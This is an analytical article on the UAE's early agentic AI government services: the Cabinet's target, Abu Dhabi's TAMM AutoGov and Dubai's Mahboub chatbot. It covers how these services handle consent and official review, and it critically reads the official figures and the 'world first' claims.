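# Early autonomous government services in the UAE: TAMM AutoGov, Mahboub and Ajman's licence renewal

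## The UAE's target and the October 2026 report

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates, and some of its governments have begun to let AI carry out public services as well as answer questions about them. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), an Emirates News Agency (WAM) report that the news site Emirates 24|7 ran on 30 October, describes three of these services: TAMM AutoGov, part of Abu Dhabi's government app, TAMM; Mahboub, the assistant of Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority (RTA), which licenses drivers and vehicles; and trade licence renewal in the small emirate of Ajman.

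WAM's headline called such services "proactive" and "autonomous". Its summary described AI as "shifting from answering questions to performing tasks", then mentioned the Cabinet's goal of making half of government services "agentic" within two years. The three services are only loosely linked to that goal, though the summary makes them look like early steps towards it. The federal Cabinet set the goal, while each service belongs to the government of a single emirate. AutoGov also came out in 2025, before the goal was set.

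### The Cabinet's target

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's Vice President and Prime Minister and the Ruler of Dubai, announced the target at a Cabinet meeting he chaired on 23 April 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as saying that a new framework aimed "to transform 50% of UAE Government sectors and services within two years" into agentic AI, meaning AI that would carry out work and make decisions autonomously. He credited the directive to the President, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a Vice President and Deputy Prime Minister, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, chairs the taskforce that has to deliver it.

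Two years from the announcement is April 2028. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), a page on the official portal, gives the less precise "by 2028". Officials and newspapers have kept repeating "within two years", as WAM did in October and Gokulan (2026) did in *UAE's next AI leap* in late November. The two years still run from April, so about seventeen months remained at the end of November.

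The Prime Minister said that over the two years to the deadline, the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new standards and how well they master the tools. He also promised training for all federal employees. *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that 80,000 government employees are due for training.

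The work that followed was mostly preparatory. On 12 May Al Gergawi briefed the Prime Minister on progress. His team was then identifying the requirements and mechanisms for reaching 50%, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). On 20 May the federal government launched its first agents, which The National (2026) listed as tools for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reported that more than 100 federal officials attended an August workshop on using AI in strategy and policy work, under the motto "human leads, AI enables". By early September a national committee had issued a practical guide in Arabic on designing services around agents.

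Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the Crown Prince of Dubai and a Deputy Prime Minister, presided as 17 partners joined the programme in late November (The National, *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join*, 2026). The partners are joining FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents without each buying its own system. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) names Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among them, and adds that the Cabinet had approved its first full strategy for agentic AI days earlier.

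The target came first, and the strategy followed about seven months later. The description of what the percentage covers has also changed, from "sectors and services" in April to "processes and services" in May and "operations, services, and tasks" in August, which affects what the half would be measured against.

### Federal and emirate governments

The UAE's constitution assigns certain matters, such as foreign affairs, defence and nationality, to the federal government and leaves the rest to the emirates. Each emirate has its own ruler, departments and apps. A shopkeeper in Ajman gets a trade licence from Ajman's economic department, and a driver in Dubai deals with the RTA; no federal ministry runs either service. The UAE Government's *Information and services* gives a total of more than 6,000 digital services, of which 1,913 are federal. On those figures, roughly two thirds are local.

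Emirate governments run all three services in WAM's report. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (DGE) runs TAMM and its AutoGov feature. The RTA is an authority of the Dubai government. The Department of Digital Ajman built the renewal system, and the emirate's economic department issues the licence.

The April plan, by contrast, provides for a phased rollout "across ministries and federal entities". SceneNow's *AI to Power Half of UAE Government Services Within Two Years* accordingly described the target as half of *federal* services. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a policy on sharing service data that does extend to local entities and the private sector. This may suggest that the Cabinet would have named local entities in the April plan if it had meant to include them.

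The emirates also have their own programmes, with separate timelines and funding. Before the federal announcement, Abu Dhabi had already set a goal of becoming the world's first AI-enabled government by 2027, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). It is spending $3.5 billion on the effort, Rashid reports in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (2026). In October 2026, Dubai started an accelerator to assess hundreds of possible uses of AI agents across 33 government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). Ajman has an AI programme too, though its officials also presented the licence renewal as support for the national direction.

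In practice, the federal and emirate governments are less separate than they are in law. The federal Prime Minister is also the ruler of Dubai, and Dubai's Crown Prince sits in the federal Cabinet. It is easy to present an emirate's success as the country's, and WAM, the national news agency, has good reason to do so.

### From chatbot to agent

When a shop's licence is three weeks from expiring, a chatbot can help only if the owner remembers the date, opens an app and asks what to do. The chatbot replies with a list of documents, the fee and a link. The owner then has to log in, type in details the government already holds, upload papers, pay, and check back later for the result.

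With an agent, the government can start the process. Software checks the expiry date and sends the owner a message. The agent retrieves the company's record, checks that the shop still qualifies, finds that one document is out of date and asks for a new copy. It fills in the application and shows the owner the fee. Once the owner agrees, it pays, files the application and sends back the new licence. Gulf News' *Agentic AI is coming to UAE government services* describes much the same sequence for a visa renewal, and notes that all the steps remain but the user no longer sees them.

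**Agentic AI** is AI that plans and carries out the steps of a task in other computer systems, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The government's own definition is close to this: AI that can understand a request, decide the steps and use the available tools to reach a goal. Vasudha Khandeparkar, an AI and data expert, told Ibrahim that an agent "can actually move the process forward". The difference is mainly access to those systems rather than the model's intelligence. A fairly modest language model might manage to renew a licence if it can write to the licensing database, but even the best model can't do so without that access.

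Agents are harder to distinguish from ordinary automation. A bank's standing order pays the rent every month without any AI. A licence renewal that always follows the same steps could also be an ordinary script, and the customer would see no difference. In the World Economic Forum article *Where should governments start with agentic AI?*, Ommundsen (2026) distinguishes the two by scope: older tools handled single tasks in isolation, while agents coordinate a whole workflow across several organisations. That helps, but a long script can also cross departments. A better test is what the software does when a case departs from the usual path, such as when the shop's document is out of date. An agent works out what to do next, whereas a script stops or follows a branch that a programmer wrote beforehand. Press releases rarely contain enough detail to tell which of the two a government has built.

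A **proactive service** is one that the government starts without a request from the customer. In the shop's case, the proactive part is the message three weeks ahead, which a simple scheduler could send. The idea predates the current interest in agents. The UAE Government's *Proactive services and lifecycle approach* cites a strategy to make all digital services proactive through more than 28 initiatives by 2023, and a charter that promises services "on time and before request, based on life events". MOHRE, the federal labour ministry, was consulting the public on proactive services in 2022. A proactive service therefore need not be agentic, and a service in which an agent does all the work is still not proactive if the customer has to request it first.

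The easiest services to start in this way are **recurring services**, which customers need at regular intervals, such as renewals, bills and routine medical appointments. The government already has the date, and last year's record contains most of the information needed for the form. Ommundsen describes a study that rated 70 government functions by how much agents could add and how hard they would be to deploy responsibly. Appointment management and document validation scored particularly well because they are high in volume and follow rules. The three services in WAM's report are similar to these easier cases.

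The third adjective in official use is "headless", and it comes from Ajman. A **headless service** is built separately from any one screen or app. In an ordinary online service, the rules, the records and the web page form a single product, and a person has to click through the page to use it. In a headless service, other software can call the same rules and records through an interface, so an app, a website or an AI agent can run the service. An agent can send the renewal request directly instead of imitating a person filling in a form. Aletihad's *Ajman becomes first government in UAE to launch headless government services* (2026) reports Digital Ajman's practical reason for the design, which is that the service will work on existing channels and on ones that nobody has built yet.

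### Identity and approval

Software that acts for someone has to identify that person, and in the UAE it usually does so through **UAE PASS**, the national digital identity, which people use on their phones to log in, prove who they are and sign documents. It dates from 2018 and is a joint product of Digital Dubai, the federal telecommunications and digital government regulator, and Abu Dhabi's DGE. According to the UAE Government's *The UAE Pass app*, it works with service providers in all the emirates, registers users by face recognition in under five minutes and stores digital copies of their official documents. To log in to a website, a user enters a phone number, email address or identity card number and then approves a notification in the app. Smart Dubai's *UAE PASS* adds that UAE courts recognise signatures made with it as equivalent to signatures on paper.

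Logging in and signing are different acts, and the difference grows when an agent is involved. A login establishes that the shop's owner is present, but not that the owner agreed to pay a particular fee on a particular day. The owner can give that agreement in two ways. With **step approval**, the customer permits a single step, such as the payment, when it comes up. With a **standing authorisation**, the customer gives permission once, in advance, for the service to act repeatedly, for example by renewing a licence every year and charging the same card. This saves the customer far more effort, but a mistake in the second year may go through without anyone looking at it.

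Neither of these is an **official review**, which is a check or decision by a government employee. The customer's approval settles whether the shop's owner wants the renewal and will pay for it, while an official's review settles whether the shop is entitled to it. In Ommundsen's opening example, a citizen applies for housing benefit on a Sunday evening and has an approval by Monday morning, without any government employee logging in. The citizen consented by applying, but no official reviewed the application.

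General phrases about human involvement tend to obscure which people are involved. Ommundsen recommends "bounded autonomy", which means deciding deliberately what agents may do and keeping people meaningfully in the loop, but the person in the loop could be a customer tapping "pay" or an inspector reading a file. In the Ajman announcement, the system "requests approval", apparently from the customer, and Digital Ajman separately mentions "human oversight where required" without listing the cases that require it. The federal guide provides for "human support when needed", which could mean only a helpline. In April, Sheikh Mohammed spoke of AI that can run a series of actions "without human intervention", but he didn't specify whose intervention he meant.

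### Official announcements as evidence

WAM is a state agency, so its October report is a government account of other government bodies' work. Most of the record is similarly official. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, ran WAM's text on Ajman, much of which consists of statements by the emirate's Crown Prince and the chairmen of the departments involved. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) introduced AutoGov in its review of the year as "the world's first AI public servant". Foreign coverage can also rely heavily on officials. Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) draws on two long interviews with TAMM's director general, who showed the reporter around.

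This is no reason to think the announcements are false, since a licensing department knows better than any outsider what its software does. The problem is more that officials use "launch" for quite different things. A government may have *announced* a function by describing what it will do, *demonstrated* it on a conference stage or in one completed case, or made it *publicly available*, so that any eligible customer can use it today. The Ajman announcement has "launch" in its headline, and its first sentence reports the completion of the UAE's first such transaction. It doesn't give an error rate or the number of renewals since then.

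## TAMM AutoGov: automatic renewals, payments and appointments in Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi launched AutoGov on 14 October 2025 at GITEX Global, an annual technology fair in the UAE, about a year before WAM grouped it with the services in Dubai and Ajman. In its launch release, the Department of Government Enablement (2025) named licence renewals, utility payments and routine healthcare appointments as recurring services that AutoGov handles. The user sets preferences once, and the software then does each task whenever it falls due.

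AutoGov builds on Abu Dhabi's earlier work on TAMM, whose name is Arabic for "consider it done". According to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, TAMM dates from 2018 and brings together services from more than 30 government entities that residents once had to approach separately. Wesam Lootah, who directs the DGE's digital arm, told Yovchev (2026), in *TAMM & AI in Government*, that the alternative to TAMM was to visit government centres or search 80 websites and apps for the right one. By the time AutoGov came out, TAMM had connected many of the bodies that hold the fine, insurance and ownership records needed for a car renewal.

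### The AI Assistant and AutoGov

TAMM has a second AI feature, the AI Assistant, which acts when a customer asks it to. The Department of Government Enablement (2024) launched TAMM 3.0 at GITEX 2024 with more than 800 services and the Assistant as its central feature. Apolitical reports that the department first described the Assistant as a source of personalised answers and recommendations. A year later, when TAMM 4.0 came out, the department described it as able to complete many services on the customer's behalf. In *Abu Dhabi puts people at the heart of AI-driven government services* (Ghaith, 2025), Khalfan Al Jasmi, a product director for TAMM, said that customers could go through every step of a service inside the chat.

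Vehicle renewal is the best-described example. Aisha Al Marzouqi, who heads customer experience and platform development for TAMM, describes it in Al Bayan's *تطوير منصة «تم» بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). A car owner used to deal with more than 12 services and procedures, including paying fines and arranging insurance. Now the owner tells the system that a vehicle needs renewing. The AI finds the vehicles linked to that person, suggests the right one, shows any fines recorded against it, and lists insurers. The owner picks an insurer, and the system completes the renewal. The AI handles much of the process, but the owner still has to start it and make at least one choice.

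AutoGov starts a service without the user having to request it. Counterpoint Research's *Counterpoint Conversations* (2025), a summary of an interview with TAMM's director general, Mohamed Al Askar, puts the saving at the two minutes a digital service might take. Two minutes a year is a small saving, and the bigger benefit is probably that users don't have to remember the due date.

The two features are easy to confuse, partly because officials and analysts use the names loosely. Counterpoint Research calls the new feature the "AutoGov AI Assistant", and Al Askar has used "AI public servant" both for AutoGov and for all the functions launched with it. TAMM also has personalised dashboards that remind people of coming deadlines, but a reminder does much less than an automatic renewal because the customer still has to act. dubizzle's *All About TAMM Drive and Transport Service Abu Dhabi*, a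 guide for motorists on a classified-ads site, presents AutoGov mainly as a reminder system that can also process "selected tasks".

### Which services it covers

Officials have given categories and examples of what AutoGov can do, but the launch release does not list the eligible services. TAMM as a whole offers more than 1,170 services.

| Task | Named by | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Licence renewals | Department of Government Enablement, October 2025 | Which licences: driving, trade, professional or others |
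| Car registration | Counterpoint Research, November 2025; Rashid, October 2026 | Who chooses the insurer, and what happens to unpaid fines |
| National identity card | Counterpoint Research, November 2025 | How an Abu Dhabi app renews a card that a federal authority issues |
| Utility payments | Department of Government Enablement, October 2025 | Which suppliers, and whether there is a limit on the amount |
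| Routine healthcare appointments | Department of Government Enablement, October 2025 | Which clinics and which kinds of appointment |

Axios also lists health insurance among the renewals the app tracks, but this doesn't mean AutoGov can buy the new policy.

It is also uncertain how many of these functions are open to every eligible resident today. In its review of 2025, the Department of Government Enablement (2026) wrote that AutoGov "automatically handles" renewals and medical appointments, and Al Askar told Counterpoint Research that TAMM was not a demo. These statements are good evidence that the DGE regards AutoGov as a live service, but weaker evidence that any particular task is available. Neither the launch release nor the review describes a completed renewal, includes a customer's account of using the service or gives the date each function opened.

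### From preferences to payment

Ruba Al Hassan, the DGE's director general of strategic affairs and future foresight, told Rashid that using AutoGov is optional. She gave her own car registration as an example: "I enter my preferences, give my consent, and then I forget about it." She is describing a standing authorisation, which matches Apolitical's description of AutoGov.

The launch release says users can "set preferences" and "customise automation", but doesn't list the settings, which might include a payment card, a preferred insurer, a maximum amount or the number of days' notice before an automated action. It is also unclear whether one consent covers every service or each needs its own, and whether consent expires. Al Hassan's example concerned a single service, which hints at separate consents but doesn't establish them. The app's own instructions may cover these points.

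After that, the due date triggers AutoGov. Lootah told Yovchev that AutoGov detects when a licence renewal is approaching, checks eligibility and coordinates across the relevant entities. Checking eligibility is harder than detecting a date, because the software has to apply the licensing body's rules to current records, which may be held by the police, an insurer or a health authority.

An official could still review the case at that point. Before the launch, the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025) reported that TAMM 4.0 would use "predictive decision processing" for routine approvals and compliance checks, to free employees for other work. Some official approvals may therefore happen without employee review, but the Media Office didn't identify which ones or link them to AutoGov. Lootah said of Abu Dhabi's AI systems in general that each deployment involves an explicit decision about where a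 human keeps full authority. He may well be right, but a customer would need to see the decision for a particular service to know where a human has that authority.

According to Axios, AutoGov "pays what's owed without being asked". The launch release doesn't mention a payment method, which matters because a customer would have different ways to block or reverse a charge with a stored card, a bank account or a digital wallet. Wio Bank became a TAMM partner at about the same time, but the DGE presented this as part of a wider set of private-sector services and didn't connect it with AutoGov.

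The last steps are the least documented. Neither the launch release nor the review of 2025 covers what notice a customer gets before or after AutoGov acts, how to cancel an authorisation, or how to correct a mistaken renewal. Al Askar told Ghaith (2025) that government services would "just happen" in the background, which suggests the designers want to send few messages, although customers can't easily object to an action they haven't been told about.

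TAMM handles this better in its photo-reporting feature, which lets residents send in a picture of a problem such as a broken streetlight. Al Askar told Axios that the responsible body can't close the case until the resident confirms the repair. A similar confirmation after an automatic renewal would be a simple safeguard, though it would bring back a little of the effort AutoGov is meant to remove.

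The DGE's launch release doesn't give AutoGov users enough detail to work out roughly when a payment will leave their account or what will happen if the account is empty. Western Australia's transport department, DTMI, publishes these details for its own automatic renewals, which make no apparent use of AI. *Direct debit vehicle licence renewals* explains that a vehicle owner applies online, enters an agreement with the department and a bank, and chooses to renew every one, three, six or 12 months. The current licence must have at least a month left to run. The department takes the money about 23 days before expiry. If payment fails twice for lack of funds, it disables the direct debit and sends an ordinary renewal notice.

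### An example: the monthly utility bill

Suppose a household in Abu Dhabi usually pays about AED 500 a month for electricity and water (the amounts in this example are invented). The bill already appears in TAMM. Microsoft, which helped build the platform, describes an official showing a visitor his utility bill and traffic fines in the app. Without AutoGov, someone in the household opens the app, checks the amount and pays.

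With AutoGov, that person would authorise utility payments once. When the next bill arrived or neared its due date, the software would find it, pay the AED 500 and presumably leave a receipt, then do the same the following month. This is about the simplest task AutoGov could have, because the household doesn't need to qualify for anything, choose an insurer or get an official's approval. Banks have automated such payments for decades by direct debit, so the AI adds very little in ordinary months.

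An agent could help more in an unusual month. If a leaking pipe pushed the August bill to AED 2,500, a direct debit would normally take the whole amount. An agent could notice that the bill was five times the usual size, hold the payment and ask the household. It would then be using step approval instead of the standing authorisation for that one bill. "Customise automation" might include a spending limit that does this, but the launch release doesn't mention one. Without a limit, the payment would go through before anyone checked the meter, and the household would have to work out whether to raise the problem with TAMM or the utility.

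Car registration raises more of these problems. An owner using the AI Assistant sees the fines on the screen and picks an insurer. If AutoGov is to renew the registration with no further involvement, it needs rules for both in advance. Permission to renew a registration might not extend to paying a speeding fine that the owner means to dispute. Insurance prices change from year to year, so "use the same company" and "take the cheapest" could lead to quite different policies. Somebody also still has to drive the car to any physical inspection it needs. Al Hassan's hope that she never has to think about her registration again is realistic for a fairly new car with no fines and an easy choice of insurer, but less so for others.

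A mistake in booking a healthcare appointment usually does little harm. If AutoGov books a check-up for a morning when the patient is working, the patient can move it, as long as they are notified in time. To avoid such clashes, the software would need some information about the patient's week as well as the clinic's.

### What the TAMM figures measure

The DGE publishes many figures for TAMM. Reports on AutoGov often include them, but the figures describe the whole platform or the AI Assistant.

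| Date | Users | Services | Work done by AI or "autonomously" | Visits avoided a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 400,000+ (Assistant only) | – | 95% of requests to the Assistant | 25 million |
| October 2025 | 3.6 million | 1,100+ | – | 34 million |
| January 2026 | 3.8 million | 1,150+ | 95% of requests | 36 million+ |
| October 2026 | 4.5 million+ | 1,170+ | 96% of 17 million+ transactions a year | – |

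The 95% figure is the most likely to mislead. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) published it in a release ahead of a prize ceremony in July 2025, three months before AutoGov came out. It referred to requests that the Assistant resolved by itself, which left human agents free for complex queries. The same percentage appears in the prize entry published by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, along with a count of 630,000 conversations. A "request" could be either a question about opening hours or a licence renewal.

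By January 2026 the DGE had widened the claim to TAMM as a whole, which it said "resolves 95 per cent of requests through AI". In October, Lootah told Yovchev that TAMM completed 96% of its transactions autonomously. The percentage has hardly changed, although it used to cover conversations with a chatbot and now covers all business on the platform.

AI agents, in the sense used here, probably don't carry out 96% of the transactions. In January the DGE counted 1.9 million service cases completed through conversational AI, apparently a running total. Even if all of them fell within a single year, they would be only about a ninth of 17 million transactions. "Autonomously" may mean only that no employee had to step in, which is also true when somebody fills in an online form and gets an instant result. If so, the 96% figure is impressive for a digital government but provides little evidence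 about agents.

The number of visits avoided must be an estimate, because nobody can count trips that people didn't make. Al Askar gave Ghaith a figure of 34 million in October 2025, and the DGE raised it to more than 36 million in January. Neither explained the method. With 17 million transactions a year, either figure implies that each transaction saves about two trips to a service centre. That is plausible if the old procedures were bad enough, and Al Marzouqi's 12 steps for a car renewal suggest that some were. But the review of 2025 also credits a customer-experience strategy with 400,000 fewer service-centre visits, about one-ninetieth of the DGE's figure. The two figures may cover different programmes and periods, but the smaller one looks more like a measured drop.

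The number of TAMM users can't be read as a share of Abu Dhabi's residents, because TAMM also serves businesses and visitors. Axios described adoption as near-universal, and 3.8 million users in an emirate of 4.1 million people seem to support that. But by October the total had passed 4.5 million, more than the January population would reach after another year of growth at the same 7.5%. The total also doesn't show how many users have authorised AutoGov to do anything.

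Counterpoint Research reported over 100 million interactions a month, of which TAMM completed 70% instantly. That is about 70 interactions for every transaction, so most must be minor, perhaps including opening the app to look something up. Satisfaction was 92.5% in the January review, again for the platform.

The launch release and the review of 2025 do not give the number of users, the number of completed tasks or the error rate for AutoGov itself. The DGE could easily produce these figures, since the software must record each payment and renewal. It would be useful to know how many people switched AutoGov on, how many later switched it off, and how often it paid or renewed something wrongly. Until the DGE publishes such figures, TAMM's popularity shows only that AutoGov has a large potential audience.

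### The "world's first" AI public servant

The DGE has described AutoGov as a world first in several ways. In the opening line of the launch release, it was the "world's first AutoGov function", which is true but uninformative because AutoGov is the department's own name. Later in the release, the chairman of the DGE, Ahmed Tamim Hisham Al Kuttab, called it "the world's first transactional AI public servant". In the January review, that description appeared without the word "transactional".

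The shortest version of the claim is the weakest, because governments had AI systems that answered the public's questions long before October 2025, including TAMM's own Assistant. "Transactional" narrows the claim to AI that completes a service. The nearest rival here is Estonia's Bürokratt, a network of virtual assistants across government websites. Deloitte describes it as letting users ask questions and complete tasks through supervised AI workflows. It is hard to establish which of the two governments first had an AI complete a transaction, partly because TAMM's Assistant may have done so before AutoGov.

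Western Australia's direct debit scheme renews a vehicle licence repeatedly on one authorisation. For the owner, this is most of what Al Hassan described, so automatic renewal does not distinguish TAMM AutoGov either.

AutoGov's combination of functions may be new. The software tracks due dates across many different services, deals with several government bodies and makes payments, all on a standing authorisation. Counterpoint Research supports a claim of this sort, writing that agentic AI was beginning to appear in online government "starting in Abu Dhabi", although its analysis rests on an interview with TAMM's head. The DGE would need to show which parts of the work AI does. If AutoGov follows a fixed sequence for each service, it is a broad and convenient system of automatic payments, and the name "AI public servant" overstates what it does.

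Abu Dhabi often uses such phrases. In late November 2026 it announced TAMM Marketplace, where people can buy and sell used cars. Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Marketplace to buy, sell used cars* (2026) presents the app as the first in the world to combine government vehicle data with the sale process.

### The AI-native programme and TAMM Global

AutoGov is one small part of Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion (AED 13 billion) "AI-native" government programme. Rashid reported on the programme in October 2026, but its funding dates back to the Digital Strategy for 2025–2027, which the DGE launched in January 2025. In the strategy, the DGE promises to digitise all government processes from end to end, move them to a cloud the emirate controls, put the administration on one shared business system and deploy more than 200 AI solutions. It projects that this will add AED 24 billion to GDP and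 create 5,000 jobs.

Much of the programme has little to do with licence renewals. Lootah told Yovchev that over 10,000 physicians use AI to see patient information during treatment, and that software scans feeds from more than 625 road cameras for hazards. The sources on the programme give its total cost but no separate budget for AutoGov.

Progress towards the 200 solutions is hard to judge. In 2025, before TAMM 4.0 came out, the Abu Dhabi Media Office counted over 100 AI uses across more than 40 government entities. In October 2026 Lootah gave the same two figures and said more than 200 further uses were in development. The published number of live uses hasn't risen in about a year, and the strategy ends in 2027. The actual number may have grown a good deal, since both counts are only "more than 100", and the DGE may have spent the year on the shared systems that Lootah considers the more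 important achievement.

Abu Dhabi is already offering TAMM abroad. On 16 October 2026, The National's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide* (2026) reported the launch of TAMM Global. The German version of the press release, *Abu Dhabi startet TAMM Global, um seine KI-basierte Regierungsplattform weltweit einzuführen* (2026), describes it as a private technology company that will offer the technology behind TAMM to other governments. A year earlier, Al Jasmi said that ministers and other officials from various countries regularly visited the "TAMM Factory" to learn how they might adapt the system.

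Those governments may find the software easier to acquire than the cooperation it depends on. Lootah said joining up more than 40 entities was more an organisational task than a technical one, and Apolitical reached a similar view. Abu Dhabi had unusual advantages. Rashid points to years of integration, money and the authority to require departments to take part. Rashid gives the example of health facilities, which can lose the right to renew their licences if they don't join the emirate's medical data exchange. A national government that has to negotiate with independent cities or regions could install the same platform and still lack the records an agent needs.

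The new company also gives Abu Dhabi a commercial reason to describe TAMM favourably. Foreign buyers have reason to ask for AutoGov's completion and error rates, and they may be better able than residents to get them.

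## Mahboub: linked vehicle services in one conversation in Dubai

Unlike AutoGov, which starts from a due date, Mahboub responds to a customer's message. Mahboub (Arabic for "beloved") is the RTA's chatbot, and Dubai residents reach it through the authority's app, its website or WhatsApp. On 22 October 2026 the RTA announced a new version that uses agentic AI. According to Emarat Al Youm's *"طرق دبي" تطوّر "محبوب" لإنجاز خدمات مترابطة باستخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a customer's request activates specialised assistants, which coordinate and carry out its linked steps. The RTA's example is paying a vehicle's fines and then renewing its registration.

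Mahboub is meant to let customers finish everything in the same conversation, in Arabic or English. They verify their identity with UAE PASS, the national digital identity, and pay through Dubai Sadad, a Dubai government payment platform that some English reports call Dubai Pay.

The RTA is starting with vehicle licensing. Emarat Al Youm gives four examples of what the first version covers: renewing a vehicle's "ownership" (the usual Arabic term for renewing its registration), paying its fines, issuing a clearance certificate and renewing a plate number reservation. A clearance certificate confirms that the owner has no outstanding dues. Three of the four services need only records and a payment, so they are easy to start with. Renewing the registration is harder because it can depend on an insurer and the car's condition.

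### From the fines to the renewal

In an invented example, a driver's registration runs out next week, and the car is eight years old with two unpaid fines totalling AED 800. Mahboub does nothing until the driver writes to it, so the service is not proactive by the definition used here, although WAM's headline suggested it was. The driver asks for a renewal and approves a login in UAE PASS.

Mahboub then checks what the transaction requires and stays with the customer until it is complete, according to Al Bayan's *"طرق دبي" تشارك في "جيتكس" بـ 13 مبادرة لتطوير التنقل بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a preview of the RTA's stand at this year's GITEX fair. For a car of this age, renewal normally requires valid insurance, a passed technical test and no unpaid fines.

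The RTA's sequence starts with the fines. One assistant would presumably find both, show the total and take the AED 800 through Dubai Sadad. The examples include paying a fine but not disputing one. Contesting a violation is a separate service, which the RTA added to its website in 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *AED 5.3 billion in Revenue Generated Through RTA's Digital Channels in 2025*. A driver who thinks one of the fines is wrong may therefore have to leave the conversation, or pay the fine and contest it later.

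Mahboub can probably see whether the car has valid insurance, since it checks the requirements, but the RTA hasn't said that it can compare or buy policies. The authority has connected insurers to its services in Dubai Now, the emirate's general government app, but Dubai Media Office's *AED 4.4 billion in Digital Revenues for RTA in 2024* describes that link as being for vehicle sales and doesn't mention renewals. If the policy has lapsed, the driver will probably have to buy a new one elsewhere and then return to Mahboub.

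A chatbot cannot test a car's brakes, but the RTA has made the test more convenient by sending inspectors to the car. Al Bayan reports that more than 30 mobile units cover over 98% of Dubai and that an inspection takes 20 to 25 minutes. The inspectors record the result directly in the RTA's system, so Mahboub could in principle retrieve it without asking the driver to upload a certificate.

Once the fines are paid, the insurance policy is valid and the vehicle has passed its test, a second assistant can file the renewal and take the fee. The RTA says a vehicle transaction can take less than five minutes. That can only apply to a driver who already has the insurance and the test result, because the test alone takes at least four times as long.

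The announcement doesn't cover what happens to a request that stalls halfway. Mahboub would save the driver a good deal of trouble if it kept a record of the unfinished renewal, detected the test result when it arrived that afternoon and offered to continue. By contrast, the RTA's example of paying fines before renewing a registration needs only a fixed script, so it shows little about how much planning the assistants do.

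### Whether the new version is open to the public

The Arabic announcement of 22 October said the RTA had developed the new Mahboub "in preparation for making it available to the public". A few hours later, Emirates 24|7 published *RTA upgrades Mahboub with Agentic AI* (2026) in English. Its headline continues "Pay fines and renew registration in Dubai in one conversation", which suggests that the public could already use it. WAM's roundup in Emirates 24|7 a week later gave the same impression.

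On 1 November, the RTA launched an updated AI strategy. According to WAM's Arabic text, which Al Bayan ran, the system "allows" customers to complete five vehicle licensing services in full through the app, the website and WhatsApp. Saseendran wrote in *Dubai motorists to face less traffic and get faster RTA services* that the upgraded platform "already enables" this. The Arabic sentence has no equivalent of "already", and it appears in a passage about developing Mahboub into a system that can complete transactions. The present tense is weak evidence that the services were available, since press releases can also use it to describe planned features.

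The same strategy counts 11 AI products that the RTA has launched, five of them in vehicle licensing, without identifying them. The new Mahboub might be one of the five, but the RTA also has AI tools for its own licensing staff.

On 6 December 2026 the RTA said it would show "Mahboub with agentic AI" at GITEX, which was due to open two days later. It again described the service in the present tense and gave no opening date, so it had not clearly confirmed that the public could use the new version. The new version may have opened quietly in the last days of October, in which case Saseendran was right.

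Customers would find it hard to tell whether they are using the agentic version of Mahboub, because the older version already renews registrations on the same three channels. A better check than a simple renewal would be to ask it to renew the registration of a car with an unpaid fine, and see whether it handles both or sends the driver off to pay the fine first.

### What Mahboub could do before

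WAM's account of a shift from answering to acting fits Mahboub's first two years better than it fits 2026. The chatbot began by answering questions. RTA's *The sophisticated 'Mahboub' AI initiative at GITEX 2018* (2018) gives a typical one, about which documents a customer needs to renew a driving licence. When Mahboub reached WhatsApp in July 2019, it offered 64 information services. Gulf Today's *RTA launches automated chat* (2019) lists vehicle registration renewal among them, so customers could read about renewing there but apparently could not renew.

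Within a year, the RTA was crediting the chatbot with processing renewals. Dubai Media Office's *RTA's Mahboub reports 610% upsurge in transactions* covers the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, when customers had reason to avoid service centres. Mahboub handled 135,128 chats in March and April 2020, up from 45,754 in January and February, and procedural transactions rose by 610%. Ahmed Mahboub, the RTA's head of smart services at the time (the chatbot shares his name), said the chatbot was effective in processing renewals of driving licences and vehicle registrations and could process some transactions without human intervention.

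The release doesn't give the number of transactions behind the 610% increase, so it could be a rise from 100 to 710 or from 10,000 to 71,000. It also doesn't specify how much of a renewal happened inside the chat and how much on a web page that the chat opened. Still, the RTA was claiming in 2020 that Mahboub acted for customers, more than six years before it announced that Mahboub would start doing so.

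Other transactions followed, such as booking, rescheduling and paying for a driving test on WhatsApp. Generative AI came only in 2024, after the first transactions, and mainly brought a large improvement in Mahboub's answers. That year the RTA raised its use of generative AI in Mahboub from 30% to 100% in both languages and reported better replies to enquiries. It also introduced a single login for Mahboub and its apps.

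All the parts of the fines-then-renewal example were available by August 2025. RTA's *Revamping Services and Initiatives Through the Virtual Assistant (mahboub)* (2025) lists both fine payment and vehicle renewal among the chatbot's services. Customers could complete licensing transactions "within minutes", using UAE PASS to verify their identity and Dubai Sadad to pay. The October 2026 announcement presents the same two systems as part of the new journey.

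Figures in the same release give WAM's story some support. Mahboub had handled over 27 million conversations and completed 800,000 transactions, or about one for every 34 conversations, so most people were still using it to ask questions. Only 1.5% of chats were transferred to a human agent, which the RTA takes as a sign of accuracy. But some customers who never reached an agent may have given up, and the transfer rate doesn't show how many did.

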